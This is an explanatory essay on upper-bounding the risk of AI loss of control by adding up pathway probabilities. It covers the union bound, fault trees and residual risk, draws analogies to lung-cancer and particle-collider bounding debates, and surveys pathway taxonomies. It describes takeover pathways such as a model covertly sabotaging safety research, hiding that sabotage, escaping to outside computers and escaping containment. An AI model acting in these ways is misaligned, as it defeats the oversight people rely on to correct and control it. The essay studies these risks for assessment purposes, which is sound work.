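# Bounding Catastrophic AI Risk by Adding Up Pathways

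## What a bounding argument claims and when it holds

A bounding argument is an argument that a risk is no higher than a stated limit. People who work on AI safety make such arguments about catastrophes that have not happened yet, especially the loss of human control over an advanced AI system. They list the ways the catastrophe could happen, set an upper limit on the risk from each, and add up the limits. The argument succeeds if the total is below an acceptable level, even though nobody has worked out the actual size of the risk.

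A bounding argument is therefore meant to show only that the risk is below a level we could accept, even if we cannot estimate it. An estimate would be more useful, but we have little to base one on, since there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate frequencies. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) add, in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, that the risk methods of the nuclear and aerospace industries carry over poorly to AI, because engineers in those industries can specify and bound the ways a system fails, whereas general-purpose AI works in open-ended environments.

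Some developers write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) observes that safety cases generally make a yes-or-no claim, such as that deploying a system does not pose "unacceptable cyber risk", and that the decision-maker must still ask how much confidence the claim deserves. A ceiling replaces "unacceptable" with a number but doesn't settle how confident to be in the claim. Someone may be 90% sure that a risk is under 1%, where the 90% is their confidence in the claim and the 1% is the ceiling on the risk.

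### The event and its pathways

An assessor first has to define the event being bounded. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system whose actions matter greatly. AI takeover is the extreme form, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity. Every takeover is also a loss of control, so an upper bound on the probability of loss of control is also an upper bound on the probability of takeover. The reverse does not hold, so a reader who sees the figure "less than 1%" should check which event it refers to. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a related outcome, permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity permanently loses both its meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. They point out that this need not begin with a disaster, since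 people could gradually delegate control to AI.

A pathway is one described route from an AI system's behaviour to the catastrophe being assessed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives the example of a model that weakens Google DeepMind's safety infrastructure, creating openings for a successor model to exploit. The AI company Anthropic uses eight pathways in its August 2026 risk report. The blogger thezvi reproduces the list in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and it ranges from holding back effort on safety research to undermining decisions within major governments. Most pathways start from misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues ends or uses means that its developers did not intend and would reject.

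A pathway's maximum is the largest contribution to total risk that the assessor thinks the evidence allows. The residual is the risk from all pathways not on the list.

The residual does not include risks that the assessor has ruled out of scope, though the two are easy to confuse. In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic assessed harmful actions by its models that go against Claude's constitution (the company's document on how Claude should behave) or are otherwise plainly undesirable. It excluded honest mistakes and intentional misuse by people. Even a well-supported upper bound on the risk it assessed would not limit the risk from misuse, and adding a term for the residual would not change this.

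### Bound and estimate

An estimate is a best guess at the risk, and it can be too high or too low. An upper bound is false only if the true risk exceeds it, so a bound can be true even when the risk is far lower. For example, "at most 100%" is a true bound on any probability, but it is useless because it rules nothing out.

Suppose a lorry driver comes to a bridge with a limit of 20 tonnes. She does not know what her lorry weighs today, but the empty vehicle weighs at most 8 tonnes and the load at most 10, so the total is at most 18 and she can cross. She still has no estimate of the actual weight, which might be 9 tonnes or 17. If the load could instead be up to 15 tonnes, the lorry could weigh up to 23, and she could not tell whether it was over the limit, because it might well be half empty.

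Likewise, if an AI developer's ceiling is above the acceptable level, the risk may still be acceptable, but the evidence was too weak to rule out an unacceptable one. Ceilings also don't rank systems by safety. A model with a ceiling of 1% may be safer than one with a ceiling of 0.5% if the first model's developer collected less evidence or rounded up more.

### The union bound

The rule that permits the adding is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality after the logician George Boole. Let A₁ be the event that the catastrophe happens by the first pathway, A₂ the event that it happens by the second, and so on, and let P stand for probability. Then

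max P(Aᵢ) ≤ P(at least one Aᵢ) ≤ ΣP(Aᵢ)

where "max" picks out the largest of the probabilities and Σ adds them all together. The right-hand side is the union bound and the left-hand side is its lower counterpart.

If a field of area 1 represents all the ways the future could go, each pathway is a patch whose area is its probability. The area the patches cover together is the probability that at least one pathway occurs. This area is at least that of the largest patch and at most the sum of all the patches' areas, which includes the overlap between any two patches twice.

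Neither the lower bound (the largest single probability) nor the upper bound (the sum) requires the pathways to be independent. (Two events are independent if the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the other.) For two pathways with probabilities of 30% and 20%, the chance of at least one is 50% if they can never happen together, 44% if they are independent, and 30% if the second happens only when the first does. All three answers lie between the largest probability, 30%, and the sum, 50%. Correlated pathways can still be added, because overlap only makes the sum higher than the true chance, so the sum is still a valid upper bound. With four pathways, the sum is at most four times the true chance that at least one occurs, because that chance is at least as large as the largest of the four probabilities.

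An assessor has a maximum for each pathway's probability but does not know the probability itself. Using these maxima on the right side still gives a ceiling on the risk, because replacing each probability with a larger number can only raise the sum. But the largest maximum on the left side is not a floor under the risk, because the true probability of that pathway may be close to zero. Showing that the risk is at least a certain size requires a defensible minimum for only one pathway.

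### Adding up expected harm

Some assessors work with expected harm, in which each possible outcome counts according to how bad it is as well as how likely. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposal for monitoring AI systems while they are in use, write it as R = Σ L(ω)p(ω), where ω is an outcome, L(ω) the harm in that outcome and p(ω) its probability. If the assessor splits the harm H in every outcome into parts, one for each pathway, then the expected values (written E) add up exactly:

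E[H] = E[H₁] + E[H₂] + … + E[Hₙ]

This is an equality, whereas the union bound is an inequality. Neither requires independence, but the equality holds only if the assessor assigns each harm to exactly one pathway.

To see why, suppose a model sabotages a safety test, and a later model that passed because of the sabotage escapes from its developer's computers and does 1,000 units of damage. If the whole sequence has a 1% chance of happening, the expected harm is 10 units. An assessor who enters it under both "sabotage" and "escape" gets 20, which is too high but still a valid ceiling. The dangerous case is when the people assessing sabotage and escape each leave the damage for the other to count, because the total is then zero and the ceiling is false. A convention such as "enter every harm where it began" avoids both errors.

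Banerjee and Raju face this problem when they divide a system's risk among its datasets, hardware and models. They call the division an operational allocation and do not claim that the three parts are causally independent; their rating procedure counts harm from interactions within the three shares. Anthropic's August 2026 report also defines risk as a sum of expected harm. thezvi accepts the sum as an accounting identity but says he does not know how to calculate or use it. His complaint has some merit, because the identity fixes only how the parts combine, and somebody still has to find a limit for each part from evidence.

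### A worked example

Take a developer that has listed four pathways to loss of control for its current model. The figures are invented.

| Pathway | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Covert sabotage of safety research | 0.5% |
| Escape to outside computers | 0.3% |
| Flaws planted in the code of later systems | 0.1% |
| Interference in government decisions | 0.1% |
| Sum | 1.0% |

By the union bound, the chance that the catastrophe happens by at least one of these four pathways is at most 1.0%. If the true probabilities equaled the maxima, that chance would be about 0.997% with independent pathways, and 0.5% if the three less likely ones could occur only alongside the first. With probabilities this small, assuming independence would barely lower the ceiling, so the developer loses little by not assuming it.

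All of this concerns the four listed routes. For the catastrophe as a whole the developer has to add the residual, r:

P(catastrophe) ≤ 1.0% + r

If the developer can defend a limit of 0.5% on r, the ceiling is 1.5%. Without a limit on r, there is no ceiling, and the total risk could be 30% even if all four maxima are correct. Reporting only the 1.0% amounts to assuming that r is zero, which needs its own evidence.

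The calculation can also start from an acceptable total risk. A developer that could accept a total of 2%, and has limited the residual to 0.5%, has 1.5% to divide among the pathways it has listed. It can then check whether the evidence shows that each pathway's risk is within its share. Banerjee and Raju use a similar risk budget, with an acceptable limit for each component of the system.

### AND and OR

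Most pathways have several steps, and the maximum for a pathway usually comes from looking at the steps. Engineers draw such structures as a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the failure and works back to its causes, with the words AND and OR at the joints. Here are the first two pathways of the example in that form, much simplified:

```
Loss of control
└─ OR
   ├─ Sabotage:  the model plants a flaw in a safety test
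   │             AND reviewers miss the flaw
   └─ Escape:    the model copies itself to outside computers
                 AND nobody shuts the copy down in time
```

Either branch is enough for the catastrophe, so OR joins the branches. Within a branch, both steps must occur, so AND joins them. An argument is disjunctive if any one of several routes is enough for the outcome, and conjunctive if every one of several stages must occur. A list of pathways normally has both features. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that blocking an essential step lowers the risk of that pathway, but anyone making a claim about overall risk must also examine the alternative routes and the weaknesses they share.

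For OR the assessor adds. For AND the assessor multiplies, and the second factor has to be a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). If the chance that the model plants a flaw is at most 5%, and the chance that reviewers miss a flaw that the model has planted is at most 10%, the line for the sabotage branch reads

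5% × 10% = 0.5%

which is the maximum in the table. With 0.3% for escape, the two branches together come to at most 0.8%.

The multiplication is justified only if the assessor has the miss rate for flaws that the model has planted, not just for flaws in general. Reviewers may miss 10% of ordinary mistakes but a far larger share of flaws that a capable system has worked to hide. An assessor who doesn't know how the two steps depend on each other can say only that both together are no more likely than the less likely step, which is 5%, ten times the product. Dependence between events can easily invalidate a product under AND, although it cannot invalidate a sum of maxima under OR. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) notes that current methods often analyse pathways one at a time, which limits how well they can model pathways combining and amplifying one another. For pathways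 that overlap, it recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams that record the conditional probabilities between events.

Omissions also have different effects under AND and OR. An assessor who forgets a step under AND in effect gives it a probability of 100%, so the ceiling is higher than necessary but still valid. Forgetting a branch under OR gives it a probability of zero, so the ceiling may be false unless the residual is large enough to cover that branch.

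### The three conditions

The inequalities are theorems, but whether a ceiling on a given risk is true depends on the assessor's inputs, which must meet three conditions.

1. *Each maximum is a true maximum.* The probability of the pathway, or its share of the expected harm, really is no higher than the figure given. A best guess will not serve, because a sum of best guesses is an estimate and can fall short of the truth.

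2. *The list, together with its residual, covers everything.* Every way in which the catastrophe could happen belongs to a listed pathway or to the residual, and the residual has a limit of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that outside reviewers draw up their own pathways and compare them with the developer's. Its example of a damaging find is a credible pathway that does not require the capabilities that the safety case is about.

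3. *The maxima hold at the same time.* This is a different matter from the independence of the pathways, which the union bound does not require. Every maximum rests on assumptions, and several may rest on the same one, for example that the developer's monitoring would reveal a model planning sabotage. Such a claim is a shared assumption. If the assessor has worked out all four maxima on the supposition that monitoring works, then 1.0% is a ceiling on the risk from those four routes given that monitoring works. To turn it into a ceiling on the risk from those routes without that supposition, the assessor must also limit the probability that monitoring does not work, or the risk in that case, when all four maxima may be too low together.

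## Bounds in medicine and physics

Scientists have used bounding arguments on risks that are easier to observe than an AI catastrophe. Two examples are arguments about what causes lung cancer and whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. In both, the upper bound starts from observations, and critics found ways it could still be wrong.

M. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University called for such arguments in a short 2001 article, *The Neglected Art of Bounding Analysis*. He was writing about environmental health, where analysts usually work out the risk from a pollutant by estimating in turn how much of it escapes, how it spreads, how much people take in and how many of them fall ill. When several pollutants cause the same disease and the science on some of them is poor, the separate estimates can add up to more deaths than actually occurred. Morgan argued that analysts could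 avoid this because what they know about the well-studied causes limits how much the others can contribute. If 100 people died of a disease and smoking killed at least 90 of them, the other causes together killed at most 10.

Ha-Duong, Casman and Morgan (2004) turned this idea into a method in *Bounding Poorly Characterized Risks* and tried it on lung cancer. They note that the subtraction would be simple if analysts knew most of the risks precisely. But analysts usually have only ranges.

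### The lung cancer calculation

About 159,200 people died of lung cancer in the United States in 2000, according to their death certificates. Ha-Duong and colleagues start from this total and treat it as exact, though they acknowledge that it isn't quite.

They then gave each of three well-studied causes a lowest and a highest share of the deaths. For smoking, they widened the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's estimate of 81%, or 83% with second-hand smoke, to a range of 70% to 95%, partly because the official method tends to understate the deaths when smoking is in decline. For radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, they used the 2% to 21% that a National Research Council committee had extrapolated from studies of underground miners. Nobody collects statistics on lung cancers caused by asbestos, so they compared several indirect estimates and settled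 on 1% to 5%. They also assumed that some lung cancers arise spontaneously, in people exposed to no carcinogen, and put these at about 1.3% of the deaths.

Some deaths have more than one possible cause. A smoker who lived in a house with a lot of radon may have died of the smoke, the radon or the two together. The method counts such a death in the highest share for each cause and in the lowest share for neither, so the three highest shares can add up to 121%. It allows for pairs of causes but not for combinations of three or more. *Bounding Analysis of Lung Cancer Risks Using Imprecise Probabilities*, a conference paper by the same authors from the year before, calls this a "zero-order approximation" and acknowledges that scientists know little about these interactions.

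Many allocations of the deaths would fit these ranges. The authors chose the one that leaves the causes as ambiguous as possible, which means assigning as many deaths as they can to pairs. A reader can roughly check the result by hand:

1. The lowest shares, which cover deaths with a single possible cause, take up 70 + 2 + 1 = 73% of the total. Spontaneous cancers take up another 1.3%, which leaves 25.7% for pairs.
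2. Each death in a pair counts under two causes, so the pairs supply 2 × 25.7 = 51.4 percentage points.
3. To get from its lowest share to its highest, smoking needs 25 of these points, radon 19 and asbestos 4, which makes 48.
4. The remaining 3.4 points are the most that other causes can have. The authors' computer calculation gives 3.2%.

| Cause | Lowest share of deaths | Highest share of deaths |
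|---|---|---|
| Smoking, active and passive | 70% | 95% |
| Radon in homes | 2% | 21% |
| Asbestos | 1% | 5% |
| All other environmental causes | 0% | 3.2% |

The last row covers diesel exhaust, arsenic, nickel, soot, general air pollution and anything else in the environment that the authors did not assess separately. They proposed that anyone whose model attributes more than about 3% of lung cancer deaths to these causes should re-examine its assumptions. They tried this plausibility test on a projection of 1,787 cancers a year from diesel exhaust, made by two associations of air quality officials. The projection passed because it was below the ceiling of about 4,700 deaths a year.

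### Greenland's objections and the reply

Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician at the University of California, Los Angeles, attacked the method in the same issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. His main complaint in *Bounding Analysis as an Inadequately Specified Methodology* (Greenland 2004) is that the authors never define a bound. He asks why the lowest share for smoking is 70%, and not 67% or 75%. If they are certain that the true share is above 70%, are they also certain that it is above 75%, and if so, why not use 75%? If they are less than certain, how much less? Greenland suspected that they preferred round numbers, and wrote that in a society that counted in twelves they would have chosen eight or nine twelfths.

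This vagueness carries over to the 3.2% ceiling. Greenland objected to its use as a gold standard for judging other people's work, because the inputs behind it could be at fault. A rival assessment that attributes 5% of deaths to other causes might be better. The inputs also leave out known sources of error, such as mistakes in measuring how much people had smoked.

He also rejected some of the mathematical assumptions. The method assumes that smokers are no more likely than other people to be exposed to radon or asbestos, but unhealthy habits, homes and jobs tend to go together. In the worked example this assumption affects only the estimate of spontaneous cancers, but by the arithmetic above, each percentage point added to that estimate lowers the ceiling by two points. The authors had also excluded combinations of three or more causes for lack of information, and Greenland pointed out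 that these could still be large.

Greenland's alternative is a full probabilistic analysis. The analyst gives every uncertain quantity a range of values with a probability for each, then runs the calculation many times, drawing values from those ranges. Moving the bottom of the range for smoking from 70% to 67% would change the answer very little, because few of the draws fall there. In a bounding analysis, the answer depends directly on the end of the range. He thought a sound bounding analysis would take so much work that the analyst might as well do the full one.

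In *Response to Sander Greenland's Critique of Bounding Analysis*, Casman, Ha-Duong and Morgan (2004) replied that Greenland had missed the point, since they had never proposed replacing standard risk assessment where the data can support it. Their method is for causes with too little data to give an analyst a good basis for the probabilities Greenland wants. They also supplied the missing definition of a bound, which is the highest or lowest share of the deaths that an expert believes a cause could account for. It is not a confidence interval. They check the bounds at the end of the interview by asking the expert to review them all and revise any that seem less secure than the rest.

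This explains what a bound means, but not how often experts' bounds turn out to be right. The authors concede that experts may be overconfident, and they claim only to set a rough limit. That is a reasonable use of the method, and Greenland has no better data on the obscure causes. But a rough limit can't settle a dispute with a rival assessment that goes slightly above it, and the original paper proposed using the 3.2% to settle such disputes.

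The reply also contains a change in the mathematics that matters more than its authors let on. After their first interview with an expert, Casman and colleagues found that they could drop the ban on three-way combinations, along with the search for the most ambiguous allocation. The highest share for the other causes is now simply what remains when every known cause has its lowest share. With the figures from the original example, this gives

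100% − 70% − 2% − 1% = 27%

or about 26% after removing the spontaneous cancers. That is more than eight times the published ceiling. The authors do not report this figure, and they stress that the example was only an illustration and that the experts were giving them different values.

The two ceilings are so far apart because only the 27% ceiling allows smoking, radon and asbestos to all be at their lowest shares at once, which leaves about a quarter of the deaths to be explained by the remaining causes. The original calculation excluded this case without any evidence against it. Under its chosen allocation, if smoking accounts for only 70% of the deaths, radon and asbestos have to be close to their highest shares. The ranges therefore allow more than 3.2%, and 27% is the safer ceiling. It is also much less useful, because almost any claim about diesel exhaust would fall below it.

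Later research on diesel suggests that the difference matters. Vermeulen, Silverman and colleagues (2013), in *Exposure-Response Estimates for Diesel Engine Exhaust and Lung Cancer Mortality*, combined three studies of American truckers and miners and estimated that diesel exhaust alone may account for about 6% of lung cancer deaths, or some 9,000 a year in the United States. They call these estimates "far from precise", so the figures do not refute the lower ceiling. Still, under the test that Ha-Duong and colleagues proposed, the diesel researchers would have to re-examine their assumptions, even though it is at least as likely that the ceiling was too low as that their estimate was too high.

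For bounding AI risk, the most useful feature of the lung cancer case is that it works from a known total to a limit on the residual, the part that the developer in the earlier worked example had to defend separately. Subtracting a *minimum* for each known cause from the total gives a maximum for all the unknown causes together, including those nobody has thought of. A developer adding up pathways cannot limit the residual this way, because the total is what the developer is trying to find.

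### Colliders and cosmic rays

No one can estimate the risk that a particle collider will destroy the Earth by counting past cases. When physicists were preparing to run the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared that it might cause one of three disasters. It might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that turns the ordinary matter around it into strange matter. Or it might trigger vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and possibly destroy the observable universe.

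Jaffe, Busza, Sandweiss and Wilczek examined these fears in a technical report published in 2000. Their argument, as Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) describe it in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, is that similar collisions already happen in nature, where cosmic rays, fast particles from space, hit matter all the time. If such collisions could cause one of the disasters, the natural ones would almost certainly cause it long before the collider did. The report suggested that natural collisions would cause such disasters at least a thousand times as often as colliders would. So if we can show that the natural rate is low, the risk from colliders must be at least a thousand times lower still.

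Tegmark and Bostrom explain that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years doesn't show that planet-destroying catastrophes are rare. Observers can only ever find that their own planet has survived, however often other planets are destroyed. Similarly, an inspector who visits only the houses still standing in a town can't conclude that fires are rare. Our survival is compatible with a typical region of space being sterilised every 10,000 years, in which case we have just been very lucky.

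They therefore look for evidence that would be visible whether or not the Earth had been lucky. For black holes and strangelets, they point out that the other planets in our solar system have not collapsed in 4.6 billion years, and that astronomers can see many stars more than 10 billion years old, which would have been easier targets than planets. Such evidence is harder to find for vacuum decay, because it travels at the speed of light, so the first sign of it would arrive together with the destruction.

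For this case they use the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose that disasters strike at a constant rate, once every τ years on average. The chance that a region of space is still intact after a time t is then

e^(−t/τ)

If τ is small, few regions last long, and most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom multiply this survival chance by an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date, and then ask how surprising a planet as late as ours would be. If τ were below 1.1 billion years, fewer than one observer in a thousand would find themselves on a planet that formed so late. They conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that such disasters happen at most about once in a billion years. With the factor of a thousand from the Brookhaven report, the annual risk from colliders is at most

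10⁻³ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹²

or one in a trillion.

The physicist Adrian Kent disputes both factors. His *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* points out that a planet that forms late doesn't have to survive any longer before observers evolve on it than one that forms early. If a disaster can strike only after a planet exists, we therefore can't infer from our late date how common such disasters are. The inference works only for disasters that would also have prevented the planet from forming. Vacuum decay seems to be one of these, since it would ruin a region of space whether or not the region contained a planet yet. It is the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom rely on the date in their extended paper, where they thank Kent for finding loopholes in their first version. For strangelets and black holes, the upper bound has to be based on the planets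 and stars.

Kent's objection to the other factor is more damaging. He notes that Jaffe and his co-authors admit that, on sufficiently conservative assumptions, their argument shows only that colliders pose less than a tenth of the natural risk. That would raise the ceiling a hundredfold, to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Physicists think those assumptions are unlikely, but to claim a ceiling of 10⁻¹² they would have to show that the chance of the assumptions being true is tiny compared with 10⁻¹², and nobody had done so. The chance that a safety argument is mistaken can easily exceed the risk it is meant to bound. Kent also doubts that one in a trillion is "reassuringly small", as Tegmark and Bostrom call it, when the loss would include everyone alive and all future generations.

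Correcting for survivorship is itself difficult because people disagree about how to reason from the fact that they exist. Garisto (2020) shows in *How to Select Observers* that the size of survivorship effects depends heavily on assumptions about how the observer was selected. This matters more for the argument from the Earth's age than for the evidence from planets and stars, which astronomers can observe directly.

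### What could play this part for AI

The death count and the cosmic-ray record both cover causes that nobody has listed. A lung cancer death appears in the total even if it came from a chemical that no one has studied. If cosmic-ray collisions destroyed stars by some unknown mechanism, there would still be fewer old stars. An assessor who wants to limit the residual for AI in the same way needs comparable evidence that covers unlisted pathways.

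Tegmark and Bostrom exclude from their bound disasters, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes, that become possible only once people have developed a certain technology. Colliders are an exception because equivalent collisions occur in nature. AI systems are not trained in nature, so billions of years without an AI takeover on Earth are no evidence about the next ten years.

The most obvious substitute is the record since people began using capable AI systems, which contains no takeover but is too short to rule out much. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is the same every year. If it were 45%, five years would still pass without a catastrophe about one time in twenty, so five such years rule out only annual risks above 45% at the usual 95% confidence. Lowering that ceiling to 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. Assuming a constant risk is also too generous, because developers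 keep replacing their systems with more capable ones. Counting conversations instead of years would give a far larger number, but a million conversations with one model are not a million separate tests of what it would do with a real opportunity to seize power.

Survivorship bias affects this record too, though less than it affects the collider case. An AI takeover that killed everyone would leave no one to record it, but people who survived a loss of control could record it if they noticed it.

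Smaller incidents are more promising, since there can be enough of them to count. An assessor might record every time a model tries to copy itself to an outside computer or tampers with a safety test. If every route to catastrophe had to pass through at least one such incident, the risk could be no higher than the expected number of incidents multiplied by the chance that an incident leads to catastrophe. This would resemble the lung cancer case, with incidents in place of deaths. But doctors record a death whatever caused it, while a capable model that sabotages its developer's research has good reason to hide the sabotage, so the count may leave out the incidents that matter most. The assessor would also need evidence that every route involves such an incident, and a gradual handover of decisions to AI might involve none.

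The closest match to the cosmic rays would be a large population of agents that have already had the same opportunities without causing a catastrophe. Human employees are one candidate. Companies have long given people access to their code and computers, and some of those people have been malicious, but humanity has not lost control of its future as a result. This offers some reassurance about an AI system that can do no more than a malicious employee. Another candidate is an earlier AI model that has been in wide use for some time, if the new model is no more capable and no better placed to do harm.

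Both comparisons depend on equivalence, as the collider argument does, and equivalence is much harder to show for AI. Physicists can compare two collisions by their energy and the particles involved, and even so Kent found that the margin could shrink from a thousand to ten. An AI system can run as thousands of copies at once, work faster than any employee and act on a plan that all the copies share, so the human record may provide little evidence about it. An older model's record is more comparable, but it covers only a few months or years and stops applying once the new model can do something important that the old one could not. Developers release new models largely because they are more capable, so the comparison is weakest for the systems whose risk is most important to bound.

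## Ways of dividing a threat into pathways

A developer with no known total risk to subtract from has to calculate its upper bound by adding up a list of pathways. To make the list, an assessor can work backward from the catastrophe, collect scenarios that people have already described, search the AI system's features for things that could go wrong, or split all the possibilities with yes-or-no questions. The method affects how much the list leaves out and how easy it is to assign a number to each pathway.

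### Working back from the catastrophe

To build a fault tree, an assessor writes the catastrophe at the top, asks what would have to be true for it to happen, and joins the answers with AND or OR. The assessor repeats the question for each answer, stopping at events for which there is some evidence.

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, used fault trees to map how an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, could seize control from humanity. In the route they model, people first build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. It produces a series of ever more intelligent successors until one is superintelligent and gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world completely. For this to end in catastrophe, six conditions must all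 hold:

1. Superintelligence by this route is possible.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the superintelligence from acting unsafely.

People disagree about several of these conditions. Some writers expect sufficiently intelligent minds to become cooperative on their own, which would make the fifth condition fail. Others reply that even a goal like playing good chess could be dangerous, because an AI might hoard the world's resources to play better. On the sixth condition, Barrett and Baum cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that nobody could deter an AI with a decisive strategic advantage.

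The second condition has the clearest branch. Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, so the maxima below are invented. They all apply to one fixed period, such as the next twenty years.

```
Seed AI is created                                ≤ 30%
└─ OR
   ├─ AI of novel design                          ≤ 21%
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ Artificial general intelligence       ≤ 10%
   │     ├─ Self-improvement specialist           ≤  6%
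   │     ├─ Neuromorphic AI                       ≤  3%
   │     └─ Other novel design                    ≤  2%
   ├─ Whole brain emulation                       ≤  5%
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ Scanning a brain in enough detail     ≤ 40%
   │     ├─ Turning the scan into a digital model ≤ 25%, given the scan
   │     └─ Running the model as a simulation     ≤ 50%, given the model
   └─ Other seed AI                               ≤  4%
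```

Here, an artificial general intelligence is at least roughly as capable as a human in all respects. A self-improvement specialist is worse than people at most things but very good at programming and AI research. Neuromorphic AI copies part of the human brain, and whole brain emulation copies all of it.

The assessor works upwards from the bottom. Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps of brain emulation gives 40% × 25% × 50% = 5%. The four novel designs add up to 21%. Adding the three main branches then gives 21% + 5% + 4% = 30%.

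To get from there to the catastrophe, the assessor multiplies by the remaining conditions, each given the ones already counted. Say containment fails in at most 50% of cases, human attempts at safe goals fail in at most 40%, the AI leaves its own goals unsafe in at most 90%, and deterrence never works. The ceiling for this route is then

30% × 50% × 40% × 90% × 100% = 5.4%

The first condition, that superintelligence is possible, needs no separate probability. Barrett and Baum define a seed AI as one capable of becoming superintelligent, so if people have created one, superintelligence must be possible. Multiplying by a further 50% to allow for doubt about this would count the same doubt twice and halve the ceiling to 2.7%.

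The upper bound also depends on correctly choosing AND or OR wherever events are combined. Barrett and Baum write in one sentence that containment fails if either the limits on the AI's self-improvement fail or people fail to confine the resulting superintelligence, but in the next sentence they require both failures. If each safeguard failed half the time, independently of the other, containment would fail 75% of the time with OR and 25% with AND. AND is the more natural reading, because if the limits on self-improvement hold, there is no superintelligence to confine.

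Barrett and Baum listed measures that designers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI improves itself, and openness to further training. They did not know whether one measure would be enough or whether an AI would need all of them, so they left the joint open, labelled it "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability. With four measures that each fail 20% of the time, independently, safety fails 0.16% of the time if one working measure is enough and 59% if all four are necessary. Averaging the two may be reasonable for a best guess. For an upper bound, the assessor has to use OR, where any single failure is enough, because the chance that at least one measure fails can never be lower than the chance that all of them do.

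A fault tree covers everything under a given branch point only if the assessor adds a catch-all, as Barrett and Baum do with "other novel design" and "other seed AI". No catch-all can cover what the event at the top of the tree excludes. Their top event leaves out AI systems that do great harm without becoming superintelligent. They also assume, for the purposes of the paper, that humanity's loss of control over its own destiny is not in itself a catastrophe. The 5.4% ceiling therefore doesn't bound loss of control, because its last three conditions concern what the superintelligence does once it is in charge. Without them the ceiling is 30% × 50% = 15%.

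The tree does help assessors compare interventions. Barrett and Baum attach interventions to its lowest events, so an assessor can ask how much each one would reduce the risk from each branch. For example, they suggest that boards reviewing risky research might have more influence over neuromorphic AI, which could require large dedicated projects, than over an AI that emerges from existing computer networks.

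They also argue that AI catastrophe is similar enough to other technological catastrophes for established methods to work. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* is more doubtful, warning that a fault tree of separate components can be inadequate because an AI system can fail in ways that nobody drew in the diagram. This objection is strongest for the parts of the tree that describe what the AI does, such as escaping containment. Whether anyone scans a human brain is a more ordinary question, which a fault tree handles well enough.

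### Collecting scenarios

All the branches of Barrett and Baum's tree belong to a single story about self-improving AI. In that story, a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) is a response to the story's dominance. People who concentrate on one story may overlook others. They also make it easy for critics to object that so many specific details are unlikely to all come true.

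Sotala looks at each main point in the story and lists what else could happen there. The options below come from four example scenarios.

| Point in the story | Options |
|---|---|
| How much power the AI gains | Decisive strategic advantage; major strategic advantage |
| How capable it must be before it turns on people | Highly capable; less capable |
| Where its power comes from | Rapid self-improvement; a gradual shift of power to AIs; a few crucial capabilities |
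| How it becomes free to act | It escapes; its owners release it to make money; it stays confined but is in control in practice |
| How many AIs are involved | One; several |

A major strategic advantage is enough to cause a catastrophe, but not necessarily to take over the world. Sotala defines a catastrophe as serious global harm with at least ten million deaths. An AI might gain such an advantage with only the crucial capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, biological warfare or manipulating people, and be unimpressive at everything else.

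Choosing one option from each row produces a scenario. In one of Sotala's examples, companies and governments hand over more and more work to AI systems because it is profitable, until the systems make all the decisions and too much depends on them for anyone to stop using them. In another, several AIs turn on humanity although each estimates that it will probably lose, because each predicts that a stronger rival will act first if it waits. This second scenario weakens the argument that a developer can set a low maximum because its model could not win and would therefore not try. A model in a race with other models might try anyway, and a failed attempt could still kill millions of people.

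The table allows 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations, of which the examples use four. Some of the other 68 make little sense, but going through them is a good way to notice a scenario that nobody has written down. This check covers only the options already in the table, and there is no way to tell from the table how many others are missing. For example, Sotala gives five reasons why people might release an AI, including terrorism, a belief that it deserves freedom, and desperation in someone close to death. Replacing the table's single entry about money with these five raises the number of combinations to 168.

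Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, collects scenarios at a larger scale, covering six risks that writers on AI commonly discuss: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. For each risk, Chin identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of how the hazard could lead to the consequence, and the flowcharts for sudden and gradual loss of control look very different.

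| | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A superintelligent AI | AIs with general capabilities |
| Event | The AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | AI displaces human labour |
| Consequence | Human extinction | Humans lose autonomy |
| Agents | One AI | Many |
| Causal path | Linear | Non-linear, with weaknesses building up across society |
| Where to intervene | Early, by halting development as models approach dangerous levels of automated research | Late, by managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met |

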